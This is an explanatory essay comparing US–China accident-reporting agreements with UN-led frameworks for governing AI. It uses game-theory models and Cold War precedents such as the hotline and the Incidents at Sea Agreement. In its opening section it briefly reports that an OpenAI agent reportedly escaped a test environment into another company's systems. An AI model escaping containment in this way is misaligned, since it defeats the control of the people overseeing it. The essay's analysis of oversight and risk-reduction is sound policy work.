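# Accident agreements between two states and UN-led frameworks for AI: which is more feasible, and why

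## What is being compared, and what would make one approach more feasible?

Governments can try to manage the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) through agreements between two rival states, or through United Nations (UN) rules and talks open to nearly every country. Both approaches produced a result in the same week of November 2026. On 19 November, US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Two days later, UN-backed talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons, which find and attack targets with little or no human oversight, ended without a commitment to binding rules. About 100 countries had wanted such rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel had opposed them,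 as Reuters reported in *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

Governments worry that AI will be misused and that it will go wrong when nobody intends harm. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software, and it decided not to release the model publicly. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, treat that announcement as the turning point in the push for new US–Chinese talks. Attackers could misuse such a model. As an example of unintended failure, Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, cites an OpenAI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself) that reportedly escaped during a test into an environment belonging to another company, Hugging Face. Agreements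 about accidents deal mainly with events like that escape, and with how a rival government might interpret them.

### The claim and its proponents

Many analysts hold that rival governments, above all those of the United States and China, can more easily agree to prevent and report AI accidents than join a UN-led framework of rules. The two countries house 90% of the world's frontier computing power, the hardware behind the most advanced models, according to *America and China are weighing co-operation and competition* (2026), an article from The Economist. *The Window Before the Workarounds*, from China Focus, counts only about two dozen frontier laboratories across both. An agreement between the two governments could therefore reach most of the places where the danger arises. Neither government would have to give up a weapon, slow a laboratory or admit inspectors, and both would suffer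 if a malfunction led to war. Under a UN-led framework, scores of governments with little frontier AI of their own would help to write rules for the two that have nearly all of it, and those two could stay out. If this is right, even a government opposed to international regulators can sign an accident agreement.

Few writers make the whole argument. James Lewis, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), makes part of it, arguing that each added participant makes agreement harder and that the UN is the wrong place to begin because its membership is so diffuse. But the article supports the claim only in part, since it concerns limits on the use of AI in biological weapons and hardly discusses accidents. Lewis also expects Russia, Europe and perhaps India to want a part in any negotiation, and considers calls for international agreements on AI premature.

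*U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025) argues that international organisations may lose influence because Washington dismisses global governance of AI, and that the hard problems will need the direct involvement of the United States and China. It cites the Cold War as a precedent, when the United States and the Soviet Union found a shared interest in preventing accidental nuclear escalation. The same passage also lists limits on chemical and biological weapons among their shared interests, so the precedent is weaker support for agreements limited to accidents. The Economist's article judges a bilateral approach more likely and reports that officials in Washington favour it.

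The idea of a modest subject comes from other writers. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) thinks that mutually binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably impossible at present, and proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each government reduces risks for its own reasons and lets the other see some of what it is doing. MacCarthy and Schonander want a regular exchange among technical experts, without bargaining. Xiao, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, would start with emergency contact points between agencies and let them develop into a fuller crisis line.

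Some writers don't think governments have to choose between the two approaches. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a conversation recorded at a UN conference, Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman discuss both, and the accompanying summary concludes that governing AI effectively will need bilateral and global cooperation together. Edelman doubts that a single world agency could keep pace with the technology, but still sees a role for international organisations. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, wants Washington and Beijing to lay the foundation, though he points out that some of the most useful precautions, such as better physical security at biological laboratories, have to happen everywhere. These writers can accept that the two powers should go first, but they deny that two powers would be enough. Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and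 the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, objects instead that the rest of the world has little say in how companies and governments build, test and govern the technology.

American and Chinese policy statements differ on the role of bodies such as the UN, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). China began to press for a UN body on AI soon after ChatGPT appeared in 2022. At the Shenzhen meeting, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, as reported in Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The preference for two-country deals may therefore be mainly American.

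### Definitions

An *accident-risk agreement* is an agreement to prevent, report or explain unintended events that could start or worsen a conflict, without limiting what either side may build. An *arms limit* caps, bans or restricts a weapon or capability. Suppose two neighbours who distrust each other both burn garden waste. A promise to telephone when sparks blow over the fence is like an accident-risk agreement. A promise to light no fire taller than a metre is like an arms limit, and someone would have to measure the fires to check that both neighbours are keeping it.

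The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, an accident agreement between two states, set rules for how American and Soviet warships and military aircraft should behave near one another, but did not limit what either navy could build. The Biological Weapons Convention, a UN-led framework from the same year, bans a whole class of weapon.

*Bilateral* means between two states, and *multilateral* means among many, inside or outside the UN. A *UN-led framework* is a set of rules, bodies or talks that states have created under the UN or a UN-supported treaty and opened to all or nearly all states. Some of these frameworks use a *consensus rule*, which lets any participating state block a decision. The Geneva weapons talks, which have 128 member states, work this way. A *nationalist government* puts national sovereignty first and distrusts international bodies that have authority over it.

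A *confidence-building measure* is a usually voluntary step, such as a hotline or advance notice of a military exercise, that makes a rival's conduct easier to interpret. Such measures became popular during the Cold War. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, links their return to the political difficulty of making or even keeping treaties and bans. An *incident channel* is one such measure, an agreed communication line and procedure for one government to tell another about a dangerous AI event.

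Such a channel is meant to prevent *inadvertent escalation*, in which a conflict grows through error or misreading although neither side chose it. In Xiao's account, an AI system might issue a false warning, or act in a foreign computer network in a way its operators never intended. The other government sees what looks like an attack, has little time or information to tell a fault from a hostile act, and retaliates.

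A *political commitment* is a promise between governments that is not legally binding and needs no ratification. Writers on AI often describe such commitments imprecisely. Werbach writes that President Joe Biden and Xi signed an agreement in 2024 that only a human could launch a nuclear strike. MacCarthy and Schonander describe the same event more exactly, as a mutual declaration that fell short of a formal agreement.

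Since September 2026, the Trump administration has used *super intelligence*, or SI, as its official name for all AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's announcement that SI should not be autonomous in major military actions therefore covered the AI systems that armies already have, as well as any future AI more intelligent than people.

### Number of parties and subject

A US–Chinese accident hotline would have both fewer parties and an easier subject than a UN treaty on autonomous weapons. If governments set up the hotline but fail to agree on the treaty, either difference might be the reason. If it is the number of parties, two rivals might also be able to agree on limits. The UN, however, could succeed with accidents where it fails with bans if the easier subject explains the result.

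History offers examples of every combination.

| | Two states | Many states |
|---|---|---|
| Accident risk and miscalculation | Incidents at Sea Agreement (1972) | Open Skies Treaty (1992), on observation flights over one another's territory |
| Arms limits | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (1987) | Biological Weapons Convention (1972) |

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021) groups Open Skies with the Incidents at Sea Agreement as a measure against miscalculation, although dozens of countries took part in Open Skies. Rivals have therefore reached agreements in large groups and agreements about limits, at least under the conditions of the Cold War and its end. Current work on AI also blurs the distinction between two-state accident agreements and UN-led frameworks. *AI and International Security* (Puscas, 2023) studied confidence-building measures for AI on behalf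 of the UN's disarmament research institute. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a charitable fund's $100,000 payment for research into an "International Autonomous Incidents Agreement", a title that does not limit the agreement to two states.

A fair test would vary either the parties or the subject while holding the other constant, and two recent cases come close. In the first, in September 2026, the parties were the same but the subject differed. Trump announced before a summit with Xi in Washington that he would not negotiate limits on AI. In the same week, Bessent disclosed that the United States had proposed a notification mechanism to China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026). This supports the view that the subject matters, though a proposal falls well short of an agreement.

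Human control over nuclear weapons is a subject that different groups of states have taken up in similar terms. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* recounts that the United States and China agreed on a joint statement even though Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies. This is limited evidence that fewer parties make agreement easier, because the obstacle in the larger forum was one particular state, and a meeting of three that included Russia might also have failed. The United States and China also needed more than a year to produce a single simple statement, so agreement was not easy even for two parties on an undemanding subject.

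The contrast between Shenzhen and Geneva is less clear-cut than either of these. Both meetings concerned human control over the use of force, not accidents in the strict sense. They differed in legal ambition as well as in the number of parties, since many governments in Geneva wanted binding law, while the two presidents exchanged a political commitment. The Geneva delegates might well have reached agreement if they had sought only a one-sentence political commitment like the one made in Shenzhen.

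### Four tests of feasibility

"Feasible" is a vague word, and advocates on each side tend to choose the meaning that suits them. Four questions make it more exact:

1. Was there an agreement at all?
2. Did the states able to cause the harm join?
3. Did anyone use the agreement in a real incident?
4. Did it survive a political break?

Neither a meeting nor a plan for more meetings passes the test of agreement. American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024. Hass calls the talks "shambolic" because the delegations arrived with different ideas of what they were there to discuss.

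Which states need to join depends on the harm in question. The United States and China are nearly enough for a failure in a frontier model, but not for autonomous weapons, because Russia and Israel also make arms. A treaty among the 100 willing countries would leave out several of the armies that matter most. The states needed may also change over time, because anyone can download and run most of the models that Chinese developers publish, so an accident or an attack could begin in a country that took part in no talks.

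It is hardest to show that an agreement would be used in a real incident. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, whom the Los Angeles Times interviewed before the September summit, thought a hotline was the most likely outcome, but said its value would depend on who staffed it and how much each government cared. An agreement can also fail to cover the incident that occurs. War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* gives the example of a Russian fighter that dumped fuel in the path of an American drone and flew in front of it, which would have broken the Incidents at Sea Agreement if the aircraft had carried a crew. Scenario exercises cited by War on the Rocks also suggest that confidence-building measures may be ineffective in a full-blown crisis, when governments would most want them.

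Even after two rival states begin talks on AI, a dispute about something else can end them. China ended climate talks with the United States in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Talks backed by both leaders may also fail to last for bureaucratic reasons, since no single American institution is clearly responsible for evaluating AI models or for the diplomacy of reducing their risks, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. An unofficial dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua has continued for seven years, through some bad periods, but its members hold no office and could not warn one government of an accident on behalf of another.

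Even an agreement that is easy to sign and lasts a long time may do little good. Governments sign most readily when a text requires nothing new of them. MacCarthy and Schonander observe that before the 2024 nuclear declaration, each side already wanted humans in control for its own reasons, and the negotiators settled only the timing and setting of the announcement. The Shenzhen understanding raises a similar doubt. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how it would work or be monitored. The two governments also have yet to decide which military operations count as major.

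Modest agreements may still be useful, since a strict treaty that no great power joins may achieve less than a hotline that gets answered. But Sheehan, who favours modest goals, admits that they may prove insufficient, depending on how the technology develops. An incident channel could pass all four tests and still leave both governments free to build and deploy a more dangerous version of the system that had failed.

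## Why might rival states agree about accidents when they cannot agree on limits?

The idea that enemies might cooperate on safety while they go on arming dates from around 1960, when American strategists began to separate arms control from disarmament. In an essay first published that year, the economist Thomas Schelling (2005) complained that talk of disarmament had crowded out a wider subject, the military cooperation by which potential enemies could make war less likely or less violent. Schelling and Morton Halperin made this common interest the essential feature of arms control in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). In terms of game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, war is not zero-sum because both sides can lose from it. According to *The Future of Arms Control*, arms control in this sense need not reduce the number of weapons.

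War on the Rocks (2026) applies the same reasoning to the United States and China. Both want to win the AI race, but neither wants an AI system to start an accidental war between them. A false intelligence report generated by AI reportedly came close to starting one in the spring of 2026.

A shared interest can't fully explain why rivals agree to hotlines more easily than to limits, however, because they also share an interest in limits. Two countries that cut their forces equally would keep the same balance of power for less money. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) begins from this puzzle. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, yet states have seldom agreed to spend less.

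### Why both sides are tempted to break a limit

Suppose countries A and B promise not to deploy a certain kind of military AI. The table gives each country's payoff, with A's first. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| | B keeps the limit | B breaks the limit |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the limit** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A breaks the limit** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps the limit, A gets 3 points by keeping it too and 4 by breaking it. If B breaks the limit, A gets 1 by keeping it and 2 by breaking it. A therefore does better by breaking the limit whatever B does, and the same is true of B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both states break the limit and get 2, although each would get 3 if both kept it. Better information about B's intentions would not help, because A gains one point by breaking the limit whether or not it trusts B.

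Stein (1982), in *Coordination and collaboration*, calls situations like this dilemmas of common interests. Governments can escape them only through an agreement that defines cheating exactly and lets each side detect it quickly. Even defining cheating is hard for AI. James Lewis points out in the CEPA article that governments can limit missiles by payload and range, but nobody yet understands AI well enough to set lasting thresholds.

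Repetition also helps. If the two countries face the same choice every year, A has to weigh one year's gain from cheating against the loss of B's cooperation afterwards. Suppose B answers any violation by abandoning the limit for good. With the payoffs in the table, A will keep its word if it values next year's payoff at least half as much as this year's. But that assumes B notices at once. If A can cheat for three years before B finds out, A has to value each year's payoff at least about 80% as much as the previous year's. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye 1985) treats the ability to recognise cheating as a condition for cooperation through reciprocity. Stein is less hopeful about repetition in general, because a state that could be destroyed can't count on endless rounds.

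A more pessimistic possibility is deadlock, Oye's term for a conflict in which at least one government prefers a race without limits to a limit that everyone keeps. The prisoner's dilemma assumes that both prefer the limit. Under deadlock, there is no bargain both would accept, and neither repetition nor inspection can create one. Oye advises analysts who see a conflict to suspect deadlock before they look for anything more complicated.

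The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) mocks academics who assume that hostile governments will limit capabilities they consider critical to their goals. Stein also came to question whether arms races are really prisoner's dilemmas, and in *Realism, Liberalism, and Strategic Choice*, a chapter of a 1990 book, was pessimistic about arms control unless one side will accept an inferior position. Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins", quoted in War on the Rocks, sounds more like deadlock than a prisoner's dilemma. But outsiders can't easily tell the two apart, because a government that would welcome a reliable limit and one that wants no limit may both refuse the unreliable limit on offer.

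### Why inspection is hard to accept

Coe and Vaynman argue that the fear of secret cheating can't by itself explain why arms limits are rare, because a government can always prove its honesty by allowing enough inspection. But inspectors also see things the government wants to keep secret.

In their model one country might arm in secret and the other watches. A limit can survive only if cheating costs more than it gains. With the discounting of future payoffs left out, the condition is:

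[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds within a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects one that has not yet succeeded. S is the reward for compliance that the cheat would forfeit, G is the gain from a successful programme and k is the programme's cost. If λ = 0.1, S = 10, G = 80 and k = 1, the right-hand side is 7. At τ = 0.5 the left-hand side is 5.5 and the limit fails. At τ = 0.7 it is 7.3 and the limit holds. With these values, the limit holds only if τ is at least two thirds.

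Coe and Vaynman call that minimum the transparency requirement. Their competing security requirement is that inspection must not reveal so much that the inspecting country would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. Suppose that any inspection able to catch more than 60% of secret programmes would also show the inspectors which bases to bomb. Inspection would have to catch at least 67% of secret programmes to be adequate but no more than 60% to be safe, so no agreement could satisfy both governments, even if each sincerely wanted one. Without this trade-off, an agreement would always be possible in the model, however strong the temptation to cheat.

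The record between the two world wars fits the theory well. The great powers limited large warships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could see it in the yard. They failed to limit air forces, because a factory that made commercial aircraft could soon make bombers. Inspectors could have told the difference, as they had in Germany after 1919. But Britain opposed inspections, partly because they would have revealed how small its stocks of war material were. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard".

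By 1996 Saddam Hussein's government in Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, but it kept obstructing inspectors, especially at the presidential palaces and the office that handled both weapons concealment and Saddam's personal security. According to Coe and Vaynman, Saddam feared that the inspections would help the United States overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

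Governments can sometimes reduce the trade-off. During the first negotiations on intermediate-range missiles, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, but later concluded that it could not accept them itself. The 1987 treaty relied on narrower inspections. At one missile factory, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was banned without revealing the design of the permitted ones. A similar device for AI would have to distinguish a banned system from a permitted one without exposing how either works.

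That would be difficult because software has most of the features that make the trade-off severe. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than equally powerful cyber weapons, since a warship is large and looks nothing like a civilian product. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the related problem that governments want to restrain a military technology without losing its civilian uses. AI is useful for almost everything, so inspectors looking for a forbidden military use might have to examine a great deal of permitted work, much of it valuable to a rival. The obstacle may not be permanent, however. Vaynman's book *Enemies in Agreement* argues that political uncertainty at home can make arms control possible, according to a summary from New Books Network (2026).

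### Why reporting accidents is different

Now suppose A and B have promised to tell each other when one of their AI systems malfunctions in a way the other state might mistake for an attack.

| | B reports | B hides |
|---|---|---|
| **A reports** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A hides** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B reports, A gets 4 by reporting and 3 by hiding, so A prefers to report. If B hides, A gets 2 by hiding but only 1 by reporting, because it has exposed its own failure and learned nothing in return. A's best choice therefore depends on what it expects B to do. If the numbers measure how much each outcome is worth to A, it should report whenever it thinks B is more likely than not to report.

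Once both countries report accidents, neither gains by stopping. But both may also get stuck hiding them, with a payoff of 2 each, because a government that wants above all to avoid the worst outcome will hide its accidents. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but may each chase a rabbit if they doubt the others. An agreement helps by changing what each government expects the other to do, which requires no inspectors or penalties.

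Stein's term "common aversions" seems to fit accidental war, but it covers only part of an accident agreement. Stein uses it for cases where the parties agree on what they want to avoid but are indifferent or divided about which of several safe outcomes to choose. Drivers must all keep to the same side of the road, though it hardly matters which. Pilots and air traffic controllers need a common language, and they use English. Choosing which office answers a hotline, or in what language, is a problem of this kind, and Stein regards the solutions as self-enforcing. Deciding whether to report an accident is closer to Stein's separate assurance game, in which both parties want the same outcome and need only be sure that the other will cooperate. Stein's example is extradition treaties.

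Whether reporting really has this structure depends on what it costs. A government gains from reporting an accident if

(p₀ − p₁) × L > c

where p₀ is the chance of escalation if it says nothing, p₁ is the chance if it reports, L is its loss from escalation and c is the cost of disclosure. That cost might include embarrassment, or what the report tells a rival about the system that failed. Suppose that an AI agent belonging to A has entered a military network in B. Without an explanation, the chance of escalation is 2%. With one, it is 0.5%. If escalation would cost A 1,000 units and disclosure costs 10, then reporting saves 0.015 × 1,000 = 15 units for a price of 10, and A should report. At a disclosure cost of 20, it should keep quiet even though B would have believed it. Hiding while the other side reports could then become each country's favourite outcome, and reporting would turn into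 a prisoner's dilemma like the one over limits.

The result also depends on trust. If B half suspects a trick, A's report might lower the chance of escalation only from 2% to 1.5%. The benefit of reporting then falls to 5 units, and A does better by staying silent. B has reason to be suspicious, because governments may falsely claim that a deliberate act was an accident. A record of honest reports on both sides makes the next one more believable, so reporting helps most where both countries already do it.

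A report works by influencing the other government's decision. An article in Air & Space Forces Magazine argues that accidents lead to war only through the decisions they trigger. If a dangerous system fails inside A's laboratory and B never notices, B has nothing to misread. The chance of escalation is close to zero with or without a report, but disclosure would still leave A 10 units worse off. The condition therefore implies that governments will explain failures their rivals have seen or soon will see, and keep the others to themselves. This is awkward for AI safety because engineers might learn as much from the hidden failures, which fear of war gives a government little reason to share.

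Accident agreements still involve a trade-off between transparency and security, but a much smaller one than limits do, because the reporting country decides what to disclose and admits nobody to its bases. This also means the other country can't know whether the reports are complete.

### Why the number of states matters, and when it does not

The payoff tables have only two players, and Oye gives three reasons why adding players makes cooperation harder. First, finding terms that suit everyone takes more time and information. In the Cuban missile crisis two governments had to understand each other, whereas in 1914 the interests of many were entangled. Second, a larger group is more likely to include a government that cares little about the future, can't control its own agencies or can't tell cooperation from cheating. Third, punishment is harder to target, because a country that responds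 to one cheat by withdrawing its own cooperation also hurts all the others.

If each state independently has a 95% chance of accepting a text, the chance that two states both accept it is about 90% (0.95²). For ten states, the chance that all accept would be about 60%, and for the 128 states in the Geneva weapons talks, which work by consensus, it would be about 0.14% (0.95¹²⁸). To give 128 states the same 90% chance as two, each would need a more than 99.9% chance of accepting.

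The calculation exaggerates the difficulty of consensus, because states don't decide independently. They consult their allies and follow larger powers. Diplomats rewrite a text when they learn who objects to it, and a small country with no strong view is unlikely to block years of work on its own. Suppose 125 of the 128 states are certain to accept and the other three each have a 50% chance of accepting. The chance of consensus is 12.5% if those three decide separately and 50% if they always move together. The chance of agreement among 128 states can therefore range from 0.1% to 50%, depending on how many are in doubt and whether they decide together.

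Which states are reluctant matters more than how many take part. Two states, one of which has only a 0.1 probability of accepting, are less likely to agree than 128 states with three doubtful members. Moving from Geneva to a negotiation between the United States and China would exclude Russia and Israel, but the United States also opposed binding rules, and it can object to a rule's content just as effectively in a meeting of two.

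The decision rule matters too. If adoption required only two thirds of the 128 states, and each still independently had a 0.95 probability of accepting, adoption would be practically certain, though the main military powers could still stay out.

Leaving states out also has drawbacks. Oye finds that smaller groups usually gain less from cooperation and often leave outsiders worse off, and that some problems can't be reduced to two parties. Two countries can open their markets to each other while everyone else stays closed, but an embargo on a critical technology fails if a single supplier outside the agreement keeps selling. An accident hotline resembles the trade agreement, since two rivals can reduce the danger of misreading each other without anyone else's help, while a limit on dangerous AI may be more like the embargo.

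Larger institutions may have one advantage. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could inspect a country and reveal only whether it had complied, which would in principle remove the conflict between transparency and secrecy. But states would have to trust that the inspectors were impartial and that none were spies. The United States reportedly used UN inspections in Iraq to gather intelligence, which gives other governments reason to doubt this.

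### What an easy agreement is worth

If accident agreements are easier to reach, that may simply be because they require so little of states. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) makes this objection about treaties in general. Scholars had noticed that states usually obey their treaties even when nobody enforces them. The paper replies with a story about a school board member who finds that one orchestra makes no more mistakes than another that rehearses more. The member concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the first orchestra may only have switched to easier music.

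States tend to choose treaties they can keep, so Downs and colleagues ask how deep a treaty is, meaning how much it changes what states would otherwise have done. The first American–Soviet agreement on strategic arms, in 1972, froze the number of land-based missile launchers at roughly the existing level. Its successor, SALT II, would have allowed nuclear weapons to increase by 50–70%. Deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. In their tariff example, Downs and colleagues find that the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to protect a 5% cut, but even permanent retaliation can't protect a cut of more than about 37%.

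Accident agreements look shallow by this standard. In the American–Soviet agreement of 1971 on reducing the risk of nuclear war, each side promised to maintain the safeguards against accidental use that it "considers necessary", according to the Federation of American Scientists. A government could keep that promise by doing what it had already planned. The duty to notify the other side immediately of dangerous incidents required rather more. Oye also warns that an analyst who sees cooperation should first suspect harmony, in which both sides would have done the same without any agreement.

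Even a shallow agreement can be valuable. Downs and colleagues focus on treaties that require states to reduce harmful behaviour, such as tariffs or arms increases, but they accept that the hotline agreement may be valuable even though it requires no such reduction. In the example of the AI agent, disclosure caused a loss of 10 units but prevented a loss of 15. If escalation meant nuclear war, the loss would be vastly greater, so a telephone call that took little effort would be worth making even if it reduced the danger only slightly. An assurance game needs no enforcement, so a lack of enforcement doesn't prove that an agreement is empty.

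This argument defends accident agreements that governments use, but a signature is weak evidence that any particular agreement is useful. A warning that one government gave another, and would otherwise have kept to itself, would be much better evidence. The same caution applies to agreements among many states. Downs and colleagues suspect that large memberships tend to produce shallow cooperation, though they say they do not know. A text mild enough for 128 governments to accept by consensus might require even less of them than a hotline does.

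## Did the American–Soviet accident agreements work?

Between 1963 and 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union made three agreements to stop an accident or misunderstanding from starting a war. They set up a hotline between their leaders, promised to warn each other about nuclear accidents, and wrote rules for warships and aircraft that met at sea. All three pass the first two tests of feasibility, because the two governments reached agreement and their own forces were the most likely to cause the war they feared. Eleven other NATO members later signed similar naval agreements with Moscow, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*. It is harder to establish whether anyone used the agreements in a real incident and whether they survived breaks in political relations, but the naval rules have the best record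 on both.

### The hotline

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 showed how badly the two leaders needed a fast way to reach each other. Before the crisis, the Soviet government had proposed better communication between heads of government, but only as part of a larger disarmament programme, according to *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, a history from Atomic Archive. In December 1962 the United States asked a disarmament conference in Geneva to consider several measures to reduce the risk of war, including communication links. Governments could adopt these measures together or one at a time. The two countries signed the hotline agreement six months later. Separating the link from disarmament probably helped, but it is hard to tell how much because the missile crisis had also frightened both sides.

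Each government agreed to keep its end of the link running and to deliver incoming messages promptly to its leader, but neither promised to send any. The link carried written messages, not telephone calls. The two governments first used it in 1967, during the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours, according to Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War*. When Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, during that war, President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American carrier aircraft were flying to the scene only to investigate. Soviet forces might otherwise have taken the aircraft for an American intervention in the war. The hotline was meant for messages like this, although nobody can show that the two sides would have clashed without the message.

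### The Accidents Measures Agreement

The second agreement grew out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in which the two countries were negotiating limits on nuclear missiles. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* describes the worry that, even with elaborate precautions, a technical malfunction, a human failure, a misread incident or an unauthorised act might trigger a nuclear war. The SALT delegations set up two working groups, one on exchanging information after a nuclear incident and the other on improving the hotline. The Federation of American Scientists recounts that they had settled the main issues by the summer of 1971. The governments signed both agreements that September, but did not agree on missile limits until the following May.

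Besides the general promise to guard against accidental use, the 1971 agreement contains four duties to inform or reassure the other side:

- If an accident, an unauthorised act or an unexplained incident might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war, the governments must notify each other immediately. The owner of the weapon must also try to make it harmless or destroy it.
- If a missile warning system detects unidentified objects, or if something seems to be interfering with the system or its communications, the government must notify the other immediately, provided that the event could create a risk of nuclear war.
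- Each government must announce in advance any planned missile launch that will go beyond its own territory in the direction of the other.
- In other unexplained nuclear incidents, each must act so as to reduce the chance of being misread, and may ask the other for information.

Only the duty to announce launches is easy to apply without judgement. In an accident, a government has to decide for itself whether the event could lead to war. The duty about warning systems is more unusual, because a government must tell its rival that it may have detected an attack. The rival can then say that it has launched nothing. But the message also reveals that the warning system can't identify what it has detected, which a government would be reluctant to admit in a crisis.

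There is little evidence that either government relied on the agreement's emergency duties in a real emergency. Nuclear accidents serious enough to require a warning are rare, so this doesn't prove that the duties were useless, but it makes the agreement's long life weak evidence of how well it would work.

### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

In 1987 the two governments added a channel for more routine messages. Each set up a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in its capital, and the two centres exchanged notices of missile launches and other information that arms agreements required. Officials could use the centres every day without involving either country's leader, so the equipment was used regularly and the staff stayed in practice.

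In June 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use the same centres for questions about cyber incidents. If an intrusion into an important American network seemed to come from Russia, the American centre could ask the Russian one about it, and vice versa. The best-known message of this kind came in October 2016, when President Barack Obama warned President Vladimir Putin against using hackers to disrupt the American election. Russia Matters says the warning went over the leaders' hotline, while other accounts say it went through the centres' cyber channel. Either way, it concerned an operation that the American government believed was deliberate. A channel built to clear up misunderstandings can carry such a warning, but it is less useful when the sender thinks there is no misunderstanding.

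### Rules for ships and aircraft

Dangerous encounters between American and Soviet forces began in the air. American aircraft collected intelligence along the Soviet border and, for a time, inside Soviet airspace. By one account, more than 200 American airmen died in the incidents that followed (Redden and Saunders, 2012, *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*). In the 1960s, as the Soviet navy grew and sailed further from home, more of these encounters happened at sea.

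Many of these encounters were deliberate. Crews bumped each other's ships, flew low over them and staged mock attacks. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber made several close passes over the American carrier Essex, then crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its whole crew, according to *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012). Soviet warships had also collided with the destroyer Walker in the Sea of Japan while the Walker was trying to stop them from disrupting flights from another carrier.

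The United States proposed talks in the spring of 1968, but the Soviet Union did not accept until November 1970. Redden and Saunders suggest three main reasons for the change of mind, and think fear of escalation was probably the most important. Earlier in 1970, the Soviet navy had held an exercise with more than 200 vessels, which showed how many ships from both fleets might be close together when something went wrong. A Soviet interpreter also told the Americans privately that naval leaders in Moscow doubted whether some of their young captains had the maturity or ship-handling skill for such encounters. The second suggested reason is that the Soviet navy by then had many intelligence ships of its own, which American crews could harass in return. The third is that relations between the two governments were improving. If any of these conditions had been missing, the Soviet Union might not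 have agreed to talks, even on an easy subject.

The May 1972 agreement requires ships to stay well clear of each other but sets no minimum distance. A ship following another must not embarrass or endanger it. Captains may not simulate attacks, launch objects towards passing ships, shine searchlights onto their bridges or manoeuvre in ways that hinder the other side's formations. Pilots must approach with caution and may not perform aerobatics over ships. Each side must give notice, normally three to five days ahead, of planned actions that would endanger ships or aircraft. A 1973 protocol also forbids simulated attacks on non-military ships. The agreement covers submarines only when they are on the surface.

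The two navies also needed to tell each other what they were about to do, so in 1974 they adopted a code of their own. The U.S. Navy's *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008), an instruction to its commanders, lists the signals. "RT9", followed by the number 6, means that a ship will cross 600 metres behind the other. "UY3" means that the ship is preparing to fire its guns in an exercise, and a number after the signal gives the direction to avoid. The other crew answers "ZL1" if it has understood and "ZL3" if it has not.

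Much of the best-known accident agreement between two rivals rested on rules that many countries had written together. The agreement requires commanders to obey the international rules for preventing collisions, and the two navies' own signal code supplements the International Code of Signals. The collision rules and the International Code both come from the International Maritime Organization, a UN agency. The two navies mainly had to add what the wider rules did not cover, such as surveillance and encounters between aircraft and ships. Without those rules, the agreement would have taken longer to write.

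When a commander thinks the other side has broken the rules, the U.S. Navy can raise the matter with the Russian naval attaché (the naval officer at the embassy) soon afterwards. It tells its officers not to call these exchanges diplomatic protests. Units then have 15 working days to send a detailed report, with charts and a record of each side's signals. Video is the most convincing evidence. Delegations of naval officers go through both sides' reports at a yearly review.

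The agreement needed no inspectors because a captain who broke the rules did so in full view of the other crew, who could film it. Neither navy had to open a base or reveal a secret to prove its case.

### Did the agreement reduce incidents?

Within two years, incidents fell from 100 to 40 a year, according to Pedrozo, who takes the figures from Eric McVadon, a retired American admiral. Air University's review of a history by the naval historian David Winkler also describes a sharp fall.

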